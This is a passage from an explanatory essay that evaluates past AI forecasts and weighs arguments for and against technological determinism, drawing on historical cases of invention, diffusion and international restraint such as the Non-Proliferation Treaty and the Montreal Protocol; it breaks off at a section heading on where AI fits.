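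- AI outperforms college graduates at many kinds of office work.
- Effective compute, which combines growth in compute with better algorithms, keeps growing about tenfold a year.
- Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars.

On the scorecard, the grader marked one prediction wrong, that open-weight models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only about three to six months behind the frontier. The very best models are still proprietary, which Aschenbrenner could cite in his defense, but the grader rejected that narrower reading of the prediction because the essay's advice to guard algorithms and weights like state secrets depends on the broader one. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a formal US government project to build it were still unresolved, and the last two predictions were about later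 years.

### Are trends easier to predict than decisions?

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* predicted trends better than decisions. Their numbers for revenue, compute and investment were close or somewhat early. But between them they also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate its AI projects and that companies would stop releasing strong open-weight models, and neither happened. A plausible reason is that revenue depends on thousands of engineers and millions of customers, whose unexpected choices partly cancel out, while nothing offsets one president's change of mind.

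The largest set of graded predictions gives this idea much less support. Since 2018 the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which it grades a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. By its own assessment, the report is better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. In the editions up to 2024, its predictions about industry scored 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics only 38%. But only four predictions were about geopolitics, and those about policy, which also mostly concerned government decisions, scored 67%.

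The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording of every prediction, so readers can sort them by who or what determined the outcome.

| Subject of the prediction | Number | Hits | Partly right | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical results and compute | 21 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 64% |
| Markets, total investment, adoption and audiences | 21 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 52% |
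| Decisions by governments or a few companies | 27 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 56% |

Predictions about technical results did best, but those about markets did slightly worse than those about decisions. For instance, one prediction was that investment in humanoid robots would tail off, but it roughly doubled. Together, the two kinds of trend, technical results and markets, score 58%, almost the same as decisions. Several predictions could reasonably go in a different row, and moving three or four could change a row's score by ten points. With so few predictions, even a 20-point gap between technical results and decisions could easily be luck.

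Hit rates also depend on how bold the predictions are. These forecasts are deliberately about unlikely events, and somebody who predicted safer ones would score higher without being a better forecaster. Trend forecasts are also hard to compare with forecasts of decisions, because a revenue forecast can be 90% right, while a forecast that China will merge its AI projects is either right or wrong.

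Probabilities make a fairer comparison possible. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, takes the gap between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results:

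(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26.

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The participants did slightly worse than that on these questions, although they had done well on most benchmarks. They had also given a 40% chance to a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category. Three questions are far too few to settle the matter, and the ratings depend on the company's judgement as well as on test results.

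Two aggregates are clear exceptions. Public concern combines millions of people's opinions, yet both the AI Digest's participants and *AI 2027* badly overestimated it. The AI Digest suspects that its chosen poll was a poor measure, because the poll's results had not changed in a year even though AI seemed much more prominent in public life. AI companies' revenue is also an aggregate, and the survey's median forecast was only about half the true figure.

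Some forecasts of decisions were right. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) lists correct predictions that the chipmaker Nvidia would fail to buy the chip company Arm, that American or British regulators would investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary promises. In October 2025, traders in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money market, also gave only a 13% chance that China would nationalise AI research.

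Most of these successes came from expecting something not to happen. That is often a sensible way to forecast politics, because most proposed laws fail and most governments carry on much as before. But this approach would not have helped anyone foresee the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic.

### Dates and direction

The State of AI Report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that, within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. That did not happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report still counts the prediction as a miss, and rightly so, since many predictions come true if there is no deadline.

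One reason Sarma and colleagues are cautious about AI forecasts is that benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguished them. Developers may also train models specifically for a test, or its questions may leak into the training data. When researchers hid one answer option in MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time. A forecast that correctly predicts a test score may therefore still be wrong about what AI can do.

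They also point out that nobody has a track record on AGI itself. An analysis of 95 past predictions of human-level AI found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. Success with short-term questions doesn't show who is right about the long term either. Among the AI Digest's participants, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. The participants were about right on benchmarks overall, but the AI Futures Project called it a naive reading to infer that the world is on track for their median date of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no relation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

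Independent checks are rare too. Sarma and colleagues note that most influential forecasting models come from one team or person, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. *AI 2027* and the State of AI Report also mostly grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report marked as correct its prediction that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", because Anthropic had raised far more than that. Anthropic does research alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), but it also builds frontier models, so a stricter grader might have disagreed.

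Sarma and colleagues think the direction of AI forecasts is more reliable than the dates. They rate growth in compute, growth in investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts for AGI as highly robust signals, and any particular date as a weak one. They call a signal robust when separate methods agree on it, which doesn't make it accurate. The methods are also less independent than they look, because forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models.

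A move towards earlier dates is good evidence that the old dates were too late, but not that the next move will be in the same direction. A forecaster who knew that their date would be earlier next year should change it now. Forecasters have moved their dates both ways, as the AI Futures Project did for automated coding. FutureSearch, which had been more cautious from the start, moved only from 2032 to 2031.

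Some decisions require knowing only the direction of AI progress. A government can start hiring people who understand frontier AI without knowing whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040. It would find it much harder to choose between building up a regulator over ten years and passing emergency powers this year, because that choice depends on when AGI will arrive.

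## Why do some hold that AI's course is fixed?

Some people believe that AI has only one possible destination, whenever it gets there. The idea is older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams turned the steady doubling of coal production into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 Adams predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological transformation of humanity inevitable, although nobody could yet predict how it would happen. Ten years later he added a social reason for this inevitability, arguing that people will do whatever it takes to build superintelligent machines because whoever builds them first stands to gain so much.

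Competition is also central to a more recent version of the argument. Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. On this view humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. Their argument has four premises:

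1. A technology appears soon after the knowledge and tools it depends on, whoever happens to be working on it.
2. A technology that offers quick and very large advantages will spread, even if governments try to stop it.
3. Societies that refuse such a technology fall behind those that adopt it.
4. AI that replaces workers offers a much larger advantage than AI that helps them.

If all four are true, somebody will eventually automate virtually every job, and the rest of us can only help or wait.

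### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Ten years later Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Barnett and colleagues also mention the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran within about a month of each other in 1937.

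In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Kelly (2010) quotes the example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Once there are railways and electric motors, somebody will surely combine them. Kelly suggests that if we could replay history, a very similar sequence of inventions would follow.

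Robert Merton, another sociologist, analysed 264 cases in 1961 and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that someone else would have made each one if the actual discoverer had not. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this with Henry Cavendish, a scientist who left many discoveries unpublished. Other people made them again, so they cannot have depended on Cavendish's particular mind. But his failure to publish did delay when they became known. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

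Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are concentrating on the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton but mention only the first of these conditions. The second matters a great deal here because funding, laws and fashion all affect what researchers work on.

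Even the first condition depends partly on decisions. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model soon after, in 2022. But Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that people deliberately pushed the technology along before it was profitable. His essay *Technocalvinism*, which the Cosmos Institute published three weeks after Mechanize's, gives two examples. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI started as a non-profit whose donors expected no return.

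### The discoveries nobody made

A list of multiple discoveries necessarily leaves out everything that nobody discovered. We can get a rough idea of how much is missing from the Poisson formula, which statisticians use to count independent chance events. If each possible discovery attracts *m* successful discoverers on average, the chance that exactly *k* people make it is

m<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>−m</sup> ÷ k!

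where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The formula implies that discoveries with three discoverers should be *m* ÷ 3 times as common as those with two. Merton had 51 of the former and 179 of the latter, so *m* is about 0.85. The chances are then:

| Number of people who make the discovery | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| One | 36% |
| Two or more | 21% |

So an impressive list of simultaneous discoveries is compatible with people missing 43% of the discoveries open to them during the period, though some of these would come later. That figure is only an illustration, since Merton's cases were not a random sample and the formula fits the rest of his list badly. The formula predicts about 13 cases with four or more discoverers, but Merton had 34. Researchers evidently crowd into some problems, and if they do, they probably miss even more discoveries elsewhere.

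Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found similar crowding in a much larger dataset. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead. They counted such papers as multiple discoveries and concluded that Merton was right to credit historical circumstances more than individual genius. But two papers can displace the same older work with quite different methods, so the finding is better evidence that someone would have improved on that work than that the improvement had to take a particular form.

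The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more cautious claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, rather than the particular devices that provide them. Simultaneous invention supports it reasonably well, because when one inventor misses a capability, another can find it. The conjecture sets no deadline, so someone could accept it and still not expect AGI until 2200.

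### Which technologies spread?

Inventing something does not guarantee that people will use it. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that civilisations developed independently of one another. Drago notes that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, and porters carried their goods. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves.

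A determinist can answer that wheels were not useful enough without oxen, and that may well be true. But if determinists conclude that a technology wasn't useful enough whenever nobody used it, no evidence could count against their theory. Drago makes this objection to Mechanize's whole argument.

Barnett and colleagues expect restrictions on a technology to fail when it offers something unique and offers it soon. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say they could do so because coal, oil and gas were good substitutes. They also accept that nobody has developed human cloning, but point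 out that any advantage from it would take decades to arrive.

These conditions have some basis. For example, a government has little reason to fear a rival's clones if they will not start work for twenty years. We can test the theory if we judge the size and speed of a technology's advantage, and the quality of its substitutes, before looking at whether it spread. But Barnett and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they chose their examples. Their main example, nuclear weapons, is also weaker than it looks, because only nine states have them. It is better evidence that someone will build a decisive weapon than that everyone will.

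The narrower claim, that humanity will develop the technologies that are too advantageous to refuse, is much weaker than the essay's original claim that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses. Drago adds that people can change what counts as a good substitute. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they sold more, and it is now competitive.

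### Selection by competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism behind all this in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. Dafoe called it military–economic adaptationism. It works like natural selection:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war.
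3. Richer and stronger societies conquer others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.
4. Over time, the technologies and institutions that help societies compete become common, and the others become rare.

Competition can spread a technology even if nobody wants it to spread. Suppose nine of ten kingdoms detest firearms and the tenth arms its soldiers with them. The nine can buy guns or risk defeat, and either way guns will be everywhere within a few generations. They will spread because rulers are trying to survive, though an observer might conclude that the spread was beyond anyone's control.

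Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, found evidence for the copying part of Dafoe's mechanism. They argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the spread of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which also suggests that the pressure varies.

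Dafoe claims that the mechanism operates only where military and economic competition is strong enough to constrain what societies do. Where competition is weak, other things, such as religion, law or taste, can determine which technologies survive. Determinism is also most plausible for whole societies over long periods, while someone studying one company over five years will mostly find people arguing and making choices. Both descriptions can be correct, since a general who refuses guns has made a real choice even if the kingdom later disappears because of it.

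Selection also requires that losing has consequences. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, gives the example of the Amish, who refuse much modern technology and still exist. In a feudal age a stronger neighbour might have conquered them, but the United States protects them, so their choice costs them some income without threatening their survival.

The number of competitors matters even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group able to build a certain AI system has a 90% chance of holding back for ten years, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody builds it is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for every group:

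| Groups able to build it | Chance that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 4% |

This is the most persuasive part of the determinist case. Restraint fails if even one group goes ahead, so widespread good intentions are not enough once many groups have the means. But the calculation assumes that each group decides independently. Only a few developers can currently build frontier AI. If they or their governments agree to hold back and can check that the others are complying, their decisions are no longer independent, and the chance that all hold back could be far higher than in the table. Whether rivals such as the United States and China would keep such an agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Restraint will become harder over time, though, because as chips and algorithms improve, many more companies will be able to afford to train a system that only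 a few can afford to train today.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will replace workers by comparing two ways of mechanising room cleaning. A vacuum cleaner helps a person work faster, but every room still needs a person. A robot that works alone doesn't, so a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same applies to virtually every job.

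Drago thinks that AI designed to help people could compete with AI designed to replace them. Individuals who fear being replaced will want it badly, and they outnumber the businesses that want to automate their staff. More customers would give its developers quicker feedback and lower costs, as happened with solar panels. Drago also proposes AI models that each represent one person's interests, and very powerful tools for narrow fields such as biology. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is developing the personal models, so Drago has a commercial interest in the argument, as Mechanize's founders do in theirs.

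Mechanize has a stronger argument than Drago on this point, at least for work where the customer cares only about the result. Drago wrote in October 2025 that tools that help workers were more useful than AI agents working alone, but agents have improved enormously since then. Drago also admits that people who have lost their jobs may be unable to keep paying for tools that help them compete, which is why he wants investors and governments to act early.

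But even if a robot can clean a room, it does not follow that every job will go to a machine. Some customers will pay for a human teacher or musician because they want a human. A law can require a human doctor to sign a prescription or a human judge to pass sentence, however good the machine is. Competition between countries would create pressure to repeal such laws, but only slight pressure where a human signature adds little expense.

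### What a fixed destination leaves open

Delaying an inevitable outcome can still be worthwhile, although Barnett and colleagues treat delay as almost irrelevant because it cannot prevent the outcome. Everybody's death is inevitable, yet a doctor who postpones one by thirty years has achieved a great deal. *Water Above the Ocean* uses the British Empire to argue that how an inevitable outcome comes about also matters very much. It holds that Britain was bound to lose its large colonies eventually. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

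The *order* in which technologies arrive is also much less fixed than Mechanize's essay suggests. Telescopes had to come after lenses, but this tells us nothing about two technologies that do not depend on each other. Imagine five inventions for attacking computer networks, each building on the one before, and five for defending them, also in sequence. If neither series depends on the other, the ten inventions can appear in

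10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252

different orders. In one of them, every defence comes before the first attack. In another, the defenders start only when the attackers have finished, and the other 250 mix the two series. A government could influence the order by funding one series more generously. Bostrom, who proposed the completion conjecture, also named this strategy: differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The two ideas are compatible, because even if people will eventually have every capability, they can still try to get the safeguards first.

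Another objection to determinism is that small events can redirect history. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. *human agency at stake*, an essay by a writer who accepts much of Mechanize's argument, replies to a colleague who stressed how much influence a few people can have at such moments. The writer thinks technologies converge in the long run because human needs and natural laws stay the same. For example, Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, long before anyone could make much use of one, and submarines became important anyway.

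Both sides have a point. Individual accidents tend to matter less over time for inventions, because if one inventor fails, another can try next year. But there is no second attempt after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. *human agency at stake* itself makes an exception for a cataclysm that destroys humanity or sends it back to the Stone Age. So anybody who thinks a badly designed AI system could cause such a disaster should care a lot about what individual developers do, even if they are sure somebody will build powerful AI.

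Who benefits from AI is also undecided. *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its ownership and uses are not. It blames most people's lack of control more on unequal ownership than on the technology. Mechanize's own optimism depends on a similar point. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed there was roughly a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize has since argued that people would still live well, partly because governments already redistribute income on a massive scale. But redistribution is a collective choice, so if the good outcome depends on voters and parliaments continuing to make it, the most important part of AI's future is still undecided.

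Drago coined "technocalvinism" for the belief that technology's course is predestined and that nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He finds it odd that people who believe this bother to recruit, and Mechanize's essay does end with an invitation to software engineers. His criticism is a little unfair, because Mechanize's founders claim that people can change when automation arrives, so they can consistently work to bring it about sooner. But given that claim, they cannot excuse their work by saying that it makes no difference. And if some people can hasten automation, others can presumably delay it. The essay omits this option when it describes the "only real choice" as hastening automation or waiting for others to do so.

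### The version that survives

If a technology is possible, offers a large and quick advantage that nothing else provides, and several capable groups keep competing for it without an agreement that holds, somebody will probably build it. The broader claim that humanity will develop the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses is too strong and much harder to defend.

AI that can do most human work plausibly meets the conditions about advantage. Companies and governments decide whether the competition continues without an agreement, so nobody can use this version of determinism to prove that an agreement is impossible. Even if they never reach one, they will affect how soon such AI arrives, what safeguards exist by then and who owns it.

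## Do societies choose their technologies?

Determinists accept that people make choices about technology, but doubt that those choices can change where it ends up. Sociologists and economists have tried to explain how choices could do so. Governments and scientists have acted on this idea by trying to hold back technologies they thought were too dangerous.

### The shape of the bicycle

The modern bicycle has low wheels, a chain that drives the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. This combination took nineteen years to become standard, according to Rosen in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, even though it can look like the only sensible design.

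In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out a theory called the social construction of technology, with the bicycle as their main example. The theory starts with groups of people who share an idea of what an object is for. Each group has its own problems with the object, and engineers can usually solve a problem in several ways. Until the groups agree on which problems matter, nobody can say which design is best. Pinch and Bijker call this openness "interpretative flexibility". It ends with "closure", when the groups come to see the problem as solved.

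The high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, preceded the modern bicycle. Its riders were "young men of means and nerve" who mostly wanted sport. Women were not supposed to ride it. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people hated bicycles enough to push sticks into the wheels. By 1890, manufacturers had recognised women as potential customers and were exhibiting lower "safety" bicycles adapted for them.

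John Boyd Dunlop, who invented the air tyre, promoted it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then somebody fitted it to a racing bicycle, which beat all its rivals, and soon no serious racer used anything else. According to Pinch and Bijker, sportsmen and the public accepted the tyre as a way to go fast, although neither group had accepted it as a cure for vibration. They add that this outcome was not logically necessary, because people could have cared more about some quality other than speed.

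A determinist can reasonably reply that once cyclists judged tyres by speed, physics determined which tyre won, so the air tyre would have won in any country. But people still chose to judge tyres by speed. AI developers face a similar choice. If they compete on how long a model can work without human help, they will probably build different systems than if they compete on how much a nurse or an electrician can do with a model's help.

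Some groups also have much more say than others. *The Social Construction of Technology* says that scholars in this tradition have written little about structural influences, and draws on organisational sociology and political economy to fill the gap. Women gained influence over bicycle design when manufacturers expected to sell to them, but a patient or a criminal suspect is usually not the customer for the AI system that a hospital or police force uses on them. *The Stories We Govern By* argues that institutions already use AI in healthcare and policing with little democratic oversight, as though this were inevitable rather than a political choice.

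### Where inventors look for profit

Economists explain the direction of technology mainly through profit. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, modelled inventors who can make tools for different factors of production, such as skilled and unskilled workers, and who choose the more profitable ones. The price effect favours tools for the scarcer kind of worker, because what those workers produce is expensive, but the market-size effect favours tools for the more abundant kind, because more people can use them.

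Suppose that the number of graduates doubles relative to the number of non-graduates. Tools for graduates now have twice as many potential users, but what graduates produce becomes cheaper. If existing technology stays the same, the model implies that the relative profit from inventing tools for graduates is multiplied by

2 × 2<sup>−1/σ</sup> = 2<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>

where the 2 is the market-size effect and 2<sup>−1/σ</sup> is the price effect. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of worker with the other.

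| σ | Market-size effect | Price effect | Relative profit from tools for graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | × 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | × 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

When σ is above 1, inventors make more tools for the workers who have become abundant. This could explain why computers helped American graduates so much after the universities expanded. When σ is below 1, inventors make more tools for the workers who have become scarce.

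Nobody in this model chooses a direction for society as a whole. But inventors respond to prices and the number of customers, and governments can change both. For example, a tax can make machines more expensive, and a health service can promise to buy a certain kind of tool.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that governments should use this influence to steer AI towards helping workers. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable, and they think only technologies that create new tasks for people do so unambiguously. For example, an airline could save money with an AI tool that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain aircraft, but that tool would make a mechanic's training almost worthless. The airline could also save money with a tool that helps trained mechanics diagnose faults they could not have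 diagnosed before.

Workers' share of national income in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century and has fallen over the past four. If automation always outweighed the creation of new work, the share should have fallen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. In American manufacturing, labour's share of the value produced dropped from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks did most to offset automation in the earlier period. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. After 1980, though, much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs, which did little to help the factory and office workers whom machines had displaced.

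This history is good evidence that the balance between automation and new work can change, but weaker evidence that anyone can change it on purpose, since no government planned the new occupations of the twentieth century.

Acemoglu and colleagues blame the present emphasis on automation on the incentives of companies, past investments that make it costly to change direction, and an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal of computer science. Their nine policy directions include tax reform, stronger competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise. Taxes can lead an employer to replace a worker with a machine even when the machine uses more resources. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. If the government taxes labour at 25% and machines at 5%, the employer pays $62,500 for the worker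 or $57,750 for the machine, and so buys the machine.

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone could apply the proposal's central idea. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he wrote that he was "not sure anyone knows" what pro-worker AI is. Ride-hailing apps show the difficulty. They made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets much less valuable and probably lowered drivers' earnings, but they also opened the job to millions of other people. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the apps were not pro-worker, but admit that the apps helped many workers. An official deciding which AI products deserve a subsidy would constantly face such cases.

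Progress in AI could also weaken their technical argument. They expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating in many jobs, because an automated system must be almost flawless, while an adviser can be useful despite its mistakes. As AI makes fewer mistakes, it will be able to do more jobs alone. A government could still favour tools that help workers, but the cost would rise, and so would the pressure from less scrupulous competitors, which Dafoe describes in his selection mechanism.

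### AI as normal technology

Even after companies have built a technology, other people can decide whether and how to use it. This idea is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They were comparing AI to electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

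Before a new AI capability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to give permission. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to refuse or to set conditions. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He expects control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes a passage in which Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist reject technological determinism and say that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

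They describe this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. So far, hospitals have adopted AI much more slowly than programmers have, as the theory predicts for work where mistakes can kill people.

However, using AI for AI research avoids most of these delays. A company can put a new model to work on its own research immediately, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. If this speeds up AI research a lot, the technology could change greatly before other institutions have adapted to the previous version.

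Control by institutions is also not the same as collective choice. Ten thousand employers could each decide to screen job applicants with AI without any public body considering whether people should have to pass such a screening to find work.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote adoption and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of their view from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". They argue that resilience spreads defences across society.

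### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and the American, Soviet and British governments agreed on a partial one that summer.

Governments then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It allowed the five countries that had already tested a bomb, by then including China, to keep their weapons if they promised to pursue disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States also protected many allies who might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

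Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. More than 30 countries have pursued or considered nuclear weapons, and most gave up. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The treaty can't be credited with the whole difference between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine. Kennedy was describing a danger, not estimating its probability, and some countries would have gone without a bomb anyway because of the cost. The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that already had one. Governments were much better at limiting the number of nuclear powers than at stopping the arms race between them. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986.

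### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

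Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened it to a nearly complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries received money and extra time, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Industry also came to support international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, began to do so in 1986 and was well placed to sell the replacements.

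In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which the use of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that such growth would also have added about 2.5°C to global warming by 2100, because CFCs trap heat and the extra ultraviolet light would have damaged plants that absorb carbon.

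These models probably exaggerate what the treaty itself achieved. Use that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and the simulations assume that people would let this continue for decades while the damage became obvious. Without the treaty, governments would much more likely have acted later, after more harm.

The treaty also survived an attempt to cheat. In 2018 scientists who monitor the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Within about two years of the first report, emissions had fallen sharply.

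### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. His administration expected to lose little, since germs are hard to control on a battlefield and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors.

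The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

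Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were also secretly continuing their programme. The treaty had no inspectors, so the American government could not easily prove that it had stopped. Besides catching cheats, inspections let honest countries reassure their rivals.

The convention may still have discouraged many countries from acquiring biological weapons, and no government today openly defends having them. But its influence is hard to separate from most armies' lack of interest in using them.

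### Heritable gene editing

Since 2012 scientists have had CRISPR, a cheap and precise method for changing DNA. If they edit an embryo, the person who grows from it can pass the change on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it.

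Many people expected somebody to create gene-edited babies anyway. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Other scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made such experiments a crime. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. No wave of edited children has followed, although an American start-up, Preventive, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to research the technique.

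National laws and the disapproval of other scientists were enough to bring about this restraint without a global treaty. They stopped almost everyone, though not the first person determined to go ahead. Countries and couples also gave up little, because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead, and any advantage to a country would be decades away, as with cloning.

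### Where AI fits

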